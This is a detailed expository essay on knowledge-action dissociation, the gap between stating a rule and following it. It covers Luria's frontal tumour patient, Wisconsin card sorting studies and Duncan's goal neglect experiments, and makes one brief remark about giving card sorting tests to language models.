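# Knowing a Rule and Failing to Act on It: Knowledge-Action Dissociation in Neuropsychology and in Tests of Language Models

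## What it means to know a rule and not follow it

Some people with brain damage can state a rule correctly and break it a moment later. *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal Arachnoidal Endothelioma* (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964) describes one of them, a 43-year-old office worker in Moscow with a tumour pressing on the front of her brain. She was told to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once, but when the examiner tapped, she tapped once. When the examiner asked what the instruction had been, she answered "When you tap once, I tap twice", and maintained that she had tapped the correct number of times.

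Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes what people can think and do, call this kind of gap a dissociation. A knowledge-action dissociation is a reliable difference between what someone can state about a rule or fact and what they do when it applies. The difference must be reliable because everyone occasionally fails to act on something they know, such as by walking past a postbox with a letter they meant to post. Showing a dissociation requires two measures from the same person. The knowledge measure is the question, recall test or other probe that an examiner uses to find out what the person knows. The action measure is the score for behaviour in the task to which the knowledge applies. For the woman in Moscow, these were the question about the instruction and the number of taps.

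The reverse also happens, when people act correctly on information they cannot report. Bell and Halligan, in *Cognitive Neurology*, give the example of blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet when an examiner makes them guess, they point to a target there more often than chance would predict. People with amnesia can improve at a test by repeating it, even though they don't remember taking it before.

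### How brain damage serves as evidence

A lesion is an area of damaged tissue. In a lesion study, researchers give the same tests to people with damage in different parts of the brain, and often to healthy people too, then use the pattern of failures to infer what each damaged region contributed. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria credits the psychologist Lev Vygotsky with suggesting in the mid-1920s that localized damage could reveal how the brain organizes higher mental functions.

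The frontal lobes are the front part of the brain's two hemispheres and make up about a third of the cortex, the brain's outer surface. A strip at the back of the lobes controls movement. The larger area in front of it, the prefrontal cortex, has no such simple function. The classic cases of people who could state a rule but didn't follow it involve damage to this area.

Brenda Milner's work in Montreal illustrates the method. Surgeons at the Montreal Neurological Institute were removing pieces of cortex to treat epilepsy and other disorders. Kolb (2022) recounts in *Brenda Milner* that she could test patients before and after the operation and had the surgeons' drawings of what they had removed. In one test, patients sorted cards by colour, shape or number and were told only whether each placement was right or wrong. After ten correct placements in a row, the examiner changed the sorting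 principle without warning, and the patient had to find the new one. Patients who lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobe completed an average of 3.3 categories out of six before surgery and 1.4 after it. Patients who had surgery further back in the brain went from 4.5 to 4.6, which suggests that the first group's decline was not simply an effect of having brain surgery.

Small changes in how an examiner runs such a test can hide the deficit. Teuber (1972), in *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, reported that his group at first found only a slight loss on card sorting after frontal wounds. The group had been warning patients that the sorting principle would change. When it retested them without the warning, its results no longer disagreed with Milner's.

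Nobody assigns lesions at random, and few lesions stay within anatomical borders. The woman in Moscow had swelling throughout her left hemisphere, as far back as the occipital lobe, and Luria and colleagues urged caution for that reason. Teuber excluded patients with tumours because tumours disturb distant parts of the brain, and studied men with shell-fragment wounds instead.

A single dissociation is a result in which one patient or group is impaired on task A and spared, or much less impaired, on task B. This may be simply because task A is harder, and so more easily disrupted by any kind of damage. A double dissociation adds another patient or group with the reverse pattern, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Milner's patients showed a double dissociation. After removals from the left frontal lobe, patients averaged 35.4 on a word-fluency test (write down as many words as you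 can that begin with a given letter) and 18.9 on a test of verbal recall. After removals from the left temporal lobe, at the side of the head, the averages were 57.6 and 12.4. The frontal group was impaired mainly on fluency, and the temporal group mainly on recall. Researchers, including Bell and Halligan, usually take such a pattern as evidence of two functionally independent processes, though how large the differences have to be is a separate statistical question.

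The tapping patient and someone with blindsight do not together demonstrate a double dissociation between knowledge and action, because both patients would have to take the same two tests, and they took quite different ones.

### Five ordinary explanations and how to check them

A patient who states a rule and breaks it may not have understood it. Repeating a rule is poor evidence of understanding, especially in the Moscow case, because the woman tended to echo whatever people said to her. However, she swapped the examiner's pronouns, which a pure echo would have kept. A better check is to have the patient use an instruction in a task where no competing response interferes. Luria and colleagues laid out rows of two to twelve slips of paper with patterns on them, told her which pattern to keep in mind, and had her pick it out. She did so without trouble, regardless of the number of slips.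 This is decent evidence that she could take in an instruction and act on it, but weaker evidence that she had understood the tapping rule, since picking out a pattern such as a plus sign is much simpler than answering one tap with two.

To rule out forgetting, the examiner has to check recall at the right moment. Someone who recites the rule before the task may have forgotten it by the time of the error, so the examiner has to ask again straight afterwards or, better, leave the rule in view. In another of the Moscow tasks, the woman had to lay out draughts pieces in a repeating row, one black and two white. She looked at a sign with the sequence written on it and still laid out a different row. Later she had to respond to a raised finger by making a fist, and after one error she gave the instruction as "Raise my finger". That error cannot count as a knowledge-action dissociation because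 she no longer had the rule right, so examiners have to score recall separately for each error.

Paralysis or apraxia (an inability to carry out skilled movements that weakness does not explain) can stop a person who knows exactly what to do from doing it. An examiner can check for this by prompting the same movement in another way, such as with a simple command or a model to copy. The woman had partial weakness on her right side, so a motor problem could have explained her failure. But she could make a fist, stretch out a finger or form a ring with two fingers when the examiner showed her how, and she could copy a tapped rhythm when the examiner wanted only one rhythm at a time, so her hand was capable of two taps. In *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of the literature on such patients, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) likewise say that neither a motor deficit nor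 a failure to understand appears to explain the gap.

Weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia, is acting against one's own better judgement, as when a smoker who knows she should stop lights another cigarette. She understands, remembers and is physically able to stop, so she would pass all the checks above. But she has a competing desire, which the tapping patient apparently does not. Researchers can check for weakness of will by choosing a task in which the wrong response has no appeal, such as tapping once, and by testing whether the person follows the rule when rewarded for doing so.

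Outside the laboratory, people usually feel some pull toward the wrong response, which makes the distinction less clear. *A translational cross-modal control-cost framework for executive breakdown* applies the label "knowing–doing gap" to three quite different people: a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who cannot resist washing her hands though she recognizes that it is irrational, a man with depression who can list the steps that would help him but takes none of them, and a patient with Parkinson's disease who can describe how to stand up but stays in the chair. All three fail to act on what they know, but the hand-washing involves a strong urge, and the patient with Parkinson's may not pass the check for physical ability. It would therefore be rash to assume that they share a mechanism with the woman who tapped once.

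The remaining possibility is that the patient is lying. An examiner can guard against this by scoring knowledge of the rule instead of relying on professed intentions. The examiner has only a man's word that he intends to stop drinking, but can mark his statement that one tap calls for two as right or wrong, because the examiner set the rule. A patient could still fake the failure, so the examiner can look for something the patient stands to gain, and for improvement under conditions that a pretender would have little reason to single out. The woman who ignored the written sign laid out the correct row once the word "black" was in black lettering and the word "white" in white, which would be odd, though not impossible, to fake.

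### Teuber's phrase and Ryle's distinction

The phenomenon is most often called "knowing-doing dissociation", a phrase Newstead and colleagues credit to Hans-Lukas Teuber's chapter "The riddle of frontal lobe function in man", published in a 1964 volume. Bigler (2009), in *Hans-Lukas Teuber and ‘The Riddle of Frontal Lobe Function in Man’*, explains that the volume grew out of a symposium at Pennsylvania State University two years earlier.

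In a 1971 lecture published the next year, Teuber described this behaviour in some of his patients. They looked at the cards in the sorting test and immediately said, correctly, that the cards could be sorted by colour, form and number. Such a patient might then say that the examiner was probably starting with colour, so the card in his hand would be wrong. He would put it down anyway, point out that it was wrong, and do the same with the next card. Teuber called this "a curious mismatch between intention and action". His patient knew he was making errors as he made them, whereas the woman in Moscow often mistook hers for correct responses. Awareness of the error is therefore not part of the definition of the dissociation, and a theory of it has to allow for both kinds of patient.

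Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results for work on the dissociation between knowing and doing, also called the "frontal lobe paradox", and kept 28 documents. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position articles, which relied on a handful of case studies from between 1936 and 1986 and in some instances on one another. The weakness of this literature matters in practice because British clinicians and lawmakers have been discussing the paradox as a reason to change how professionals assess mental capacity. They are concerned that a patient who talks sensibly in an interview can look far more self-sufficient than he is. However, the search terms did not include "goal neglect", the name for ignoring a task requirement that one has understood and can still state, so the review may have missed relevant experiments. It is therefore better evidence about how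 the label has been used than about the phenomenon itself.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which predates Teuber's chapter, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. This distinction seems to fit these cases well. His best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering a true proposition about how to act. One can consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly, so considering it intelligently would require first considering another proposition, and so on without end. People do act intelligently, so they must at least sometimes do so without consulting a proposition first.

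Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that fits fairly well when a person has a skill but can't put it into words, as a witty man may have no recipe for jokes. The tapping patient seems to have had both kinds of knowledge, rather than only knowledge-that. She could say that one tap called for two, and she could copy a rhythm when she had a model, but she seems not to have combined these abilities when the examiner tapped. One could say that she lacked the know-how to apply this rule at this moment, which is true but only redescribes the failure.

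Settling the philosophical dispute would not help either. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and other philosophers have defended Ryle against them. Whichever side is right, the patient still taps once, and a clinician still needs experiments to find out where, between hearing the signal and moving the hand, the rule stops having an effect.

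## Frontal patients who repeat an instruction and do something else

The woman in Moscow knew where she was and what day it was. She could raise a hand, close her eyes or point to her nose when asked. But she had trouble with instructions about how to respond to a later signal. Luria and colleagues tested this at her bedside in September 1962 with a series of small tasks, changing the signal, the response or the amount of help each time. Her performance across these tasks is better evidence of what had gone wrong than the tapping failure alone.

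### Taps, fists and hands

In the tapping task the examiner left ten seconds or more between signals, so she was not under time pressure. After her first failure he asked what she had done, and she correctly said that she had tapped once. He asked whether that was the right response, and she said yes. She could describe both the rule and her own action accurately, but she didn't seem to notice that they disagreed. She had the same difficulty with the reverse rule, which called for one tap in response to two.

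She tapped correctly for short stretches, and she learned to do so through long training in which the examiner reinforced each correct response. Then tiredness, a pause, a distracting conversation or a new instruction would bring back the copying. It seems that she had understood the rule but that it only weakly guided what she did.

When she had to answer a raised finger with a fist, she sometimes lost track of the rule. On one attempt she stated it correctly, raised a finger, and then said that she should raise a finger. But on another attempt she said "I will raise my fist" while raising her finger. Forgetting cannot easily explain that error, because she stated the rule as she broke it.

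In both tasks she could also imitate the signal, so she may simply have had a strong urge to copy. To test this, the examiner told her to tap once whenever she saw a drawing of a cross, which offers no movement to copy. She did nothing, but when he asked whether she had carried out the instruction, she said "I tapped once." After further attempts she said that she had to show the cross. An urge to copy therefore cannot fully explain her failures. Luria and colleagues concluded that she failed whenever she had to translate a signal into a different kind of response. She copied the signal when she could and otherwise did not respond.

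The examiner next took hold of her hand and made it tap each time the cross appeared. After a few repetitions she began to tap by herself, but even a short interruption by another task wiped out the effect. The same method failed completely with the fist and finger.

Her words and movements separated most sharply in a task that required her to raise her left hand at "one" and her right hand at "two". She described both halves of the rule correctly, but did nothing at "one" and raised her left hand at "two". The examiner then had her practise only saying "left" to "one" and "right" to "two", which she did eight times without a mistake. When he asked for the movements again, he gave nine commands. She said the correct word seven times and was silent twice. Five of the nine commands were "two", and she did not raise her right hand for any of them. She moved her left hand for three of the five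 and neither hand for the rest.

Her right side was weak. She could raise "her hand" on a direct command, but Luria and colleagues don't say which hand, so weakness may have contributed to her never raising the right one. It would not explain why she moved the left hand at "two", or why her left hand had repeatedly stayed still at "one" before the practice. The eight correct words are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because someone can learn to answer "one" with "left" as a pair of words without having any movement in mind. Her earlier description of the full rule is better evidence that she knew what to do.

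### Could she take in instructions and notice mistakes?

Luria and colleagues considered whether she could handle only a few items at a time, so that a rule with several parts overloaded her. They tested this with the search through the slips of paper. She did just as well when the slips lay face down and she had to turn them over one by one, which counts against a general shortage of capacity. However, the paper gives no count of trials or errors, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

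That left the possibility that she could not compare the outcome of an action with the instruction. When asked to judge her own gestures, she usually seemed to compare them with the examiner's gesture instead of with the rule, and answered "correct" if the two matched. If the problem was with feedback from her own movements, she should have been better at judging somebody else's.

The examiners therefore brought in another person, who made mistakes on purpose, and asked her to judge his responses. She did somewhat better, but not reliably. In one run, the other person had to raise a fist at the word "one". She correctly accepted a fist and rejected a finger, but then rejected a fist and explained that he should have shown his fist. Luria and colleagues called the results inconclusive. They could not repeat the test because her condition worsened and she needed an operation. Another patient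 with frontal damage judged other people's errors better than his own, as expected. Even if the first patient had shown the same clear advantage, it would have been difficult to interpret, because the run with the other person used a spoken "one" instead of a gesture that a response could match, and that alone may have made it easier.

They also recorded changes in her blood vessels and in the electrical properties of her skin, which normally accompany the orienting reaction, the body's response to something new or important. Telling a person to count certain sounds, or warning that a shock will follow them, should make the sounds important and the reaction stronger. These instructions had no effect on her reactions. But she reacted weakly or not at all to most sounds anyway, so there was little reaction for an instruction to strengthen. The result is therefore weak evidence that instructions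 had lost their influence even over involuntary responses.

### Luria's explanation: speech that no longer regulates action

Luria based his account of these failures on work on children that Vygotsky had begun. According to that work, other people's speech directs a small child's actions at first, then the child uses her own speech, and later still she directs complex actions through silent inner speech. For example, a parent tells a toddler to wait, an older child mutters "wait" to herself, and an adult waits without saying anything. Psychologists use the term "verbal regulation of action" for this use of words, spoken or silent, to start, stop and order what one does.

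On this view, frontal damage leaves habitual movements largely intact but prevents an instruction from producing a pattern of brain activity strong enough to dominate competing patterns. The patient can still repeat the instruction but makes impulsive or repeated movements instead of carrying it out. One example is perseveration, which is continuing a response after it has stopped being correct.

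Some of the bedside results fit this account well. When the examiner told the woman to shake hands three times, she went on shaking, yet when asked what she was supposed to do, she said she should shake hands three times. He then had her say "one-two" while shaking hands twice. Sometimes she said the words without moving, and sometimes she said them and kept shaking. Saying the instruction aloud gave her no more control. However, her tumour could also cause a forced grip that was hard to stop, so the handshake is not the clearest example.

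Other results suggest that speech was only part of the problem. She also failed when the instruction was a visible row of black and white draughts pieces that she had to continue. Luria and colleagues accepted this and described the loss of verbal regulation as the most obvious part of a wider difficulty with complex or symbolic instructions. How closely the instruction resembled the action seems to have mattered more than whether it came in words or pictures.

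A second patient complicates the account. Luria and Tsvetkova (1964), in *The Programming of Constructive Activity in Local Brain Injuries*, describe a 30-year-old shop director who had had four operations for a frontal tumour. They asked him to copy patterns with coloured blocks. He managed when each visible shape in the pattern matched a block. When the shapes crossed the edges of the blocks and he had to work out which blocks would produce them, he fiddled with the pieces, built something else or gave up.

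Tsvetkova then gave him a written list of steps, which included counting the squares, starting with the top row, laying the blocks from left to right, and comparing his row with the pattern. None of the steps specified where a particular block should go. Using the list, he built patterns far more complex than those he had failed at, including one with sixteen blocks, in five to seven minutes on average. After some days he knew the list by heart and recited it as he worked. When the experimenter tried to stop him from reciting it, the patient said he could not build without doing so.

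So this man could still use words to guide his actions, whereas repeating the rule did not help the woman. The difference may be that each line of his list named something to do immediately, while her rule named a response to a signal that had not yet arrived. This is a guess based on two people with different tumours doing different tasks, and the man also had practice and constant prompting from the experimenter. Still, his case counts against the idea that frontal damage simply disconnects speech from action. It also suggests testing whether any patient who states a rule and breaks it can follow the rule once it is divided into immediate steps.

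### How much the Moscow case can support

Luria and colleagues called the woman "more or less representative" and said they had checked their results on other patients, including some who had lost tissue from both frontal lobes and controls with damage elsewhere in the brain. The paper gives no scores for either group, so readers cannot tell how often frontal damage or damage elsewhere produces the pattern. The woman died about 24 hours after her operation, so the tests could not be repeated on her.

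Tiredness and the swelling in her brain both complicate her results. She tired during each hour-long session, and the examiners varied the order of the tasks to allow for this. But tiredness was one of the things that brought back her copying, so it may have lowered her scores throughout.

Her speech was also less well preserved than the contrast between her words and movements implies. She echoed questions and got stuck on earlier answers. When asked for opposites, she correctly gave "white" for "black", then gave "white" for "high" as well. The same tendency to repeat affected her hand movements. She often stated the rule correctly while making the wrong movement, which is a more accurate description than saying that her knowledge was intact and her action impaired.

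The case does show that a person can say what a rule requires while breaking it, but we need larger groups of patients with better-defined lesions to tell how far frontal damage is responsible. *Some cognitive effects of frontal-lobe lesions in man* reports on patients who had frontal tissue removed from one side of the brain to treat epilepsy. Patients with surgery on either side had fairly consistent trouble learning to give different responses to different signals, although they performed normally on many tests of intellect, perception and memory. The task resembles the one with the two hands, but the patients had to learn the pairings as they went along, so their failures don't show that they knew a pairing and didn't use it.

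### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

Brenda Milner's card-sorting results also have the strength of coming from patients with well-defined lesions, and they have a similar weakness. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test came out of research on monkeys that had to abandon a rule they had learned, and Kolb describes how Milner brought it into neuropsychology. The examiner lays out four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The patient then takes cards one at a time from a deck of 128 and places each below one of the four.

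Suppose the next card shows three green circles. It matches the green stars by colour, the three crosses by number and the blue circles by shape. If colour is the current principle, the patient should soon learn this from the examiner's answers and keep matching by colour until the unannounced change makes it wrong. The test ends when the patient completes six categories, each a run of ten correct cards, or uses up the deck.

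Examiners usually count perseverative errors, in which a patient sorts a card by the old principle after it has stopped being correct, separately from other errors. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009) reviews Milner's 1963 report that patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobe made more perseverative errors than patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobe or to other lobes. The groups did not differ significantly on other errors. If the first group had just been careless or easily distracted, one would expect them to make more errors of every kind. Their main difficulty was giving up a principle that had recently worked.

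A low score does not by itself show a knowledge-action dissociation. Nobody tells the patient the rule, so he may sort wrongly because he has not worked it out. Patients' remarks while sorting are therefore essential evidence. Teuber's patients, who announced that a card was wrong and put it down anyway, knew more than their scores showed. But such remarks were spontaneous, and a patient who sorts in silence may know just as much or nothing at all.

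Milner's stylus maze comes closer to the tapping task because the examiner explains the rules at the start. Kolb describes a board with ten rows of ten nail heads. The patient has to learn a hidden path from the bottom left corner to the top right by touching the nail heads with a metal pointer. Diagonal moves are forbidden. A counter clicks loudly after each wrong choice, and the patient must then go back to the previous nail head. Frontal patients broke these rules far more often than healthy people or patients with other lesions. Not knowing the path could not explain this, since a person who is lost can still avoid diagonal moves. Forgetting the rules could explain it, and to rule that out the examiner would have to ask for the rules straight after a violation, as in later experiments on goal neglect.

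Researchers have also disputed how specifically poor card sorting points to frontal lobe damage. Reitan and Wolfson (1994), in *A Selective and Critical Review of Neuropsychological Deficits and the Frontal Lobes*, note that all of Milner's patients had epilepsy severe enough to need surgery. Long-lasting seizures and medication can themselves impair thinking, and the brain may have developed differently if the illness began in childhood. None of Milner's patients with frontal removals completed more than three categories. A 1980 study by Robinson and colleagues included people with other kinds of brain damage. In it, 43 per cent of frontal patients completed four or more categories, while 39 per cent of patients with damage elsewhere completed three or fewer.

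Frontal damage does seem to lower scores on average. Nyhus and Barceló cite a combined analysis of 42 studies in which frontal patients completed fewer categories and made more perseverative errors than other patients. But they also cite a study in which the test correctly classified only 62 per cent of 91 patients. One person's low score is therefore not enough to infer frontal damage, let alone a gap between knowledge and action.

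### What happened when examiners gave away the sorting rules

If patients sort cards badly because they have not discovered the three sorting principles, telling them the principles should help. Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage*, tested this with 35 frontal patients, 11 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. Nearly all the patients had a single area of damage, located by brain scans.

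Everyone sorted the full deck in the usual way, and then 64 more cards after hearing that the possible principles were colour, shape and number. The patients then sorted another 64. This time the examiner told them to begin with colour and warned them whenever the principle changed, but did not say what the new principle was.

In 25 of the frontal patients, the damage involved the outer side of the frontal lobe or the upper part of its inner surface. In the other ten, it involved the lower part of the inner surface. The table compares how these two broad groups did.

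| What the examiner disclosed | Cards | Outer side or upper inner surface (25 patients) | Lower inner surface (10 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "correct" or "incorrect" | 128 | Few categories, many perseverative errors | No significant impairment |
| The three possible principles | 64 | Still well below healthy people | More lapses after a run of correct cards |
| The principles, the starting one, and a warning at each change | 64 | Categories more than doubled, but problems remained | Near-perfect performance |

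Hearing the three principles did not close the gap between the 25 patients and healthy people, because both groups did somewhat better in the second round. Many patients had already named the principles unprompted, which suggests that they had little to gain from hearing them. The 25 also tended to repeat a response that the examiner had just called incorrect, which patients with damage elsewhere rarely did. Stuss and colleagues concluded that in most frontal patients the problem was "not the lack of knowledge but the use of knowledge".

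That conclusion is reasonable for the knowledge the examiner had disclosed, but a patient who knows that the principle must be colour, shape or number still has to work out which one applies now and notice when it changes. The second round therefore rules out ignorance of the three possible principles as the main cause of failure, but it does not show that patients knew the correct response to each card and gave a different one.

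The warnings in the third round helped much more. A warning tells the patient that the old principle no longer applies, and it also interrupts him just when he needs to stop what he has been doing. If the information made the difference, the original failure was partly a lack of knowledge, but if the interruption did, patients had the knowledge and needed a push to act on it. Practice may also have helped, since the rounds always came in the same order and the healthy people did not take the last one.

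Telling patients the sorting principles may also make some of them lapse more often. Stuss and colleagues counted a lapse whenever a patient made an error after at least three correct cards in a row. The ten patients with damage to the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes averaged 1.7 lapses over the first 128 cards and 2.6 over the next 64, after they had heard the principles. The comparison across all groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the finding is tentative. The extra information may have made these patients think about something they had been doing more or less automatically. In an earlier study by Stuss's group, patients who had undergone frontal lobotomy also got worse at sorting once they knew the three principles. Examiners cannot assume that disclosure adds knowledge and leaves the rest of the task unchanged.

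A more direct test would tell patients the exact rule in force, have them sort by it, and ask them to state it after each error. The third round came close at the start, when the examiner told patients to sort by colour, so they knew exactly what to do until the rule first changed. Stuss and colleagues did not score those cards separately, and they do not report asking patients to repeat the rule. Researchers now give card sorting to language models, and they too must choose whether to tell the model the possible rules or the rule in force. A wrong sort is a candidate for a knowledge-action dissociation only if the model was told the rule in force.

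## Goal neglect: a rule recalled afterwards and ignored during the task

John Duncan and his colleagues in Cambridge developed a task in which the examiner explains every rule beforehand, checks that the person can repeat it, and asks for it again later. Unlike in card sorting, the person has no rule to discover. Some people ignored one of the rules for trial after trial and then stated it correctly. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues called this goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996).

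Goal neglect has three identifying features. The person fails grossly to follow a rule, often on nearly every trial where it matters. The person also recalls the rule correctly when tested afterwards. Finally, the failure is much more common in people with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The first two features make goal neglect a knowledge-action dissociation. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, use a slightly different list, which adds the finding from a 2008 experiment that performance depends on how complex the instructions were, not on how complex each trial is.

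### The letter-monitoring task

*The central executive component of working memory*, a progress report by Baddeley and Duncan from about 1991, describes the original task in detail. Its figures come from early groups of participants, so they may not match those in the 1996 paper.

Pairs of letters or digits appear side by side on a screen, thirteen pairs in a trial. Each pair stays for a fifth of a second, and the next one follows a fifth of a second later. A trial runs like this:

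1. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT appear. The person must read aloud the letters on that side and ignore all digits.
2. Ten pairs go by, five of them letters.
3. A plus or minus sign flashes in the centre. Plus means "watch the right from now on" and minus means "watch the left".
4. Three more pairs go by. The last two are letters.

Suppose the trial begins with WATCH RIGHT and the first five letter pairs are X E, B C, H A, L Q and T M. The person should say "E, C, A, Q, M". If a minus sign then appears, followed by N F and R Y, the person should switch to the left and say "N, R". Someone who ignores the sign says "F, Y".

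On half the trials the sign points to the side the person is already watching, so people who ignore it still get those trials right. Baddeley and Duncan therefore scored trials in sets of four, two with a switch and two without. To pass a set, a person had to get at least one trial of each type right.

The procedure included several precautions against misunderstanding and forgetting. After a practice trial, the experimenter asked the person what to do at a plus and at a minus, and repeated the rule and the practice until the person answered correctly. Two slips of paper stayed on the table throughout, with the word MINUS to the person's left and PLUS to the right. After twelve trials, the experimenter asked for the rule again.

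### Healthy adults and frontal patients

Of 90 healthy adults aged 29 to 47, 60 passed the first set of four trials. Another 14 passed the second, and one more passed the third. The remaining 15 ignored the sign for all twelve trials, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 repeated the rule correctly when the experimenter asked.

The participants also took the Culture Fair test, a measure of fluid intelligence that uses simple shapes and patterns. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average had ignored the sign, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average had done so. Few people had scores that extreme, so the overall correlation between neglect and errors on the test was only 0.38. It rose to 0.54 in a group of 41 people in their sixties, who included more low scorers. In that group, neglect had almost no correlation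 with vocabulary (0.05), which suggests that the task was not simply a test of language, even though it depended on spoken instructions.

Baddeley and Duncan also tested seven people whose head injuries had mainly damaged the frontal lobes, and five ignored the sign. That is a far higher proportion than 15 out of 90, but the group is tiny and the report does not give the patients' answers when asked for the rule. *A goal activation approach to the study of executive function* (Nieuwenhuis, Broerse and colleagues, 2004) summarizes the fuller results of 1996. Neglect was much more severe in patients with frontal damage and somewhat more severe in older adults. Patients with damage to the parietal lobes, further back in the brain, showed no more of it than matched healthy people, so brain injury in general does not seem to be enough to cause neglect.

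Duncan and colleagues took these findings as support for the broad claim that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. The seven early patients roughly fit this claim, with Culture Fair scores averaging 11 points below those of healthy people matched for age, background and reading. But an individual's score did not reliably predict neglect. One patient who ignored the sign scored 97, while the two who obeyed it scored 94 and 96. A shared cause is plausible, but a correlation in healthy people and a deficit in patients are not enough to establish one.

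### When people neglect a rule

*Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* (Duncan, 1995) proposed that frontal control matters most when a task is new or when little in the surroundings prompts the right action. Consistent with this, neglect in the letter task occurred mainly at the start, and people who had passed one set of four trials rarely failed another. However, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues note that later studies of delayed intentions did not confirm that neglect ends with the first correct response.

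Prompts and feedback made a large difference. After the first twelve trials, the experimenter asked all 90 adults to repeat the rule. For half of them, the experimenter also asked after each later trial which sign had appeared, which side they had watched and whether they had responded correctly. Seven of the 15 who had been ignoring the sign then began to obey it. In the older group, the experimenter eventually pointed out each error, and everyone was using the sign by the end, so they had been physically able to switch sides in the time available. The woman in Moscow, by contrast, kept returning to copying even after training.

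The number of requirements also seems to matter. Baddeley and Duncan asked 38 people doing the letter task to also press one key if a dot appeared above the letters and another if it appeared below. Those who were told the dot rule before the letter task was explained missed an average of 3.17 early dots in the first block. Those who were told it afterwards missed 6.61, and their misses correlated much more strongly with errors on the Culture Fair test (0.64 against 0.12). Everyone could still describe the dot rule. The order of the instructions had no such effect on neglect of the plus and minus signs, perhaps because the dot rule takes only a few sentences to explain and so adds little when it comes first. The groups were small, and Baddeley and Duncan wanted the result repeated.

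### A rule that nobody had to use

Adding a task lengthens the instructions and gives people more to do at once. Bhandari and Duncan describe an experiment, published by Duncan's group in 2008, that separated these two effects. Each trial showed a pair of digits, usually with a coloured shape around each, and the correct response depended on how well the shapes matched.

| What appears | What to do |
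|---|---|
| Shapes that differ in both colour and form | Nothing |
| Shapes that match in colour or form, but not both | Press the key on the side of the larger digit |
| Shapes that match in both | Nothing |
| Digits without shapes | Add them and say the total |

One group learned all four rules, while the other never heard about adding. The main trials were the same for both groups and always included shapes. The experimenter told the four-rule group that digits would not appear without shapes.

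That group was nevertheless much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. When the shapes matched in both colour and form, people commonly pressed a key as though only one feature had matched. Many of them stated the neglected rule correctly afterwards, and neglect was again associated with low fluid intelligence.

The demands of each trial cannot explain why the two groups performed differently, since both saw the same displays and had the same three rules to apply. The difference must have arisen earlier, when one group was learning about a task it would not have to do. However, this group had also practised adding. Every adding trial calls for an answer, so the practice may also have made people readier to respond when they should have done nothing.

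Duncan's group explained goal neglect with what it called a task model. As people listen to instructions, they assemble the rules into a mental structure that will control what they do. Space in this structure is limited, so the rules compete for it, and people may fail to act on a rule that is weakly represented. The structure must also be durable, because people apparently kept the adding rule in it even after hearing that they would not need it. On this account, neglect depends on the total amount of instruction, so any extra rule should make neglect of the others more likely.

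### Extra rules in the same part of a task

Bhandari and Duncan tested that prediction by varying where the extra rules belonged. The 32 participants in their first experiment were aged 40 to 67 and had no history of neurological illness. Each participant learned four tasks, each combining two sub-tasks with largely separate materials, such as vehicles and books. Trials from the two sub-tasks came in random order.

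In the simple version of the vehicle sub-task, a picture of a motorbike appeared with two letters below it. The participant had to touch the lower-case letter, or the dot beneath it if there was one. These exceptions made up 25 per cent of trials, and Bhandari and Duncan called them critical trials. They expected neglect on these trials because the exceptions were uncommon and the symbol that marked them was easy to confuse with the usual one.

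The complex version had four pictures instead of one. A minus or plus sign indicated whether to look at the left or right half of the screen, and the participant then had to find the motorbike there and ignore the car. The rule about the letter and the dot applied only after that. The extra rules were irrelevant to this final choice, and Bhandari and Duncan scored it separately, so a participant who picked the wrong picture could still make the final choice correctly. Each participant did four tasks, which covered every combination: both sub-tasks simple, both complex, and one of each in either order.

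On critical trials, extra rules within a sub-task clearly lowered accuracy on its final choice, while extra rules in the other sub-task had no significant effect. Extra rules about vehicles, for example, did more harm to the vehicle sub-task than extra rules about books, which would not be expected if only the total number of rules mattered.

A second experiment with 48 people showed the same pattern on critical trials. When Bhandari and Duncan pooled the two experiments, accuracy on critical trials was 92.4 per cent when the sub-task was simple and its partner complex, and 82.8 per cent when the sub-task was complex and its partner simple, although both conditions had the same total amount of instruction. On ordinary trials, the pooled data showed a small effect of rules in the other sub-task, so those rules may do some harm, but much less than rules in the same sub-task.

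As another check on the load of each trial, half the blocks included some trials from a complex sub-task that showed just one picture, so the participant could go straight to the final choice. In the first experiment, accuracy on critical trials was 84.0 per cent with one picture and 81.4 per cent with four, not a significant difference. The second experiment had a gap of about two points in the same direction, so showing one picture may have helped slightly, but having learned the extra rules lowered accuracy far more than having to use them. Participants were not rushed, since they had up to 20 seconds to respond.

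### How the wrong response settled in

In the second experiment, Bhandari and Duncan also changed the order of the instructions. One group heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other, while a second group heard them mixed together, step by step. The order made no detectable difference, and people who had heard the mixed version often regrouped the rules by sub-task when they recited them. The structure of the task seems to have determined how people grouped the rules, regardless of the order in which they heard them.

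Bhandari and Duncan therefore looked at what people did when they first tried to use the rules. For every case in which someone got half or fewer of one type of trial right within a sub-task, they tracked the responses from the first practice trial onwards. At first, people gave the correct response about 40 per cent of the time, and the error they eventually settled on about as often. Over about ten trials, the correct response almost disappeared and that error became the usual response. People also got faster, as they would if they were settling into a routine.

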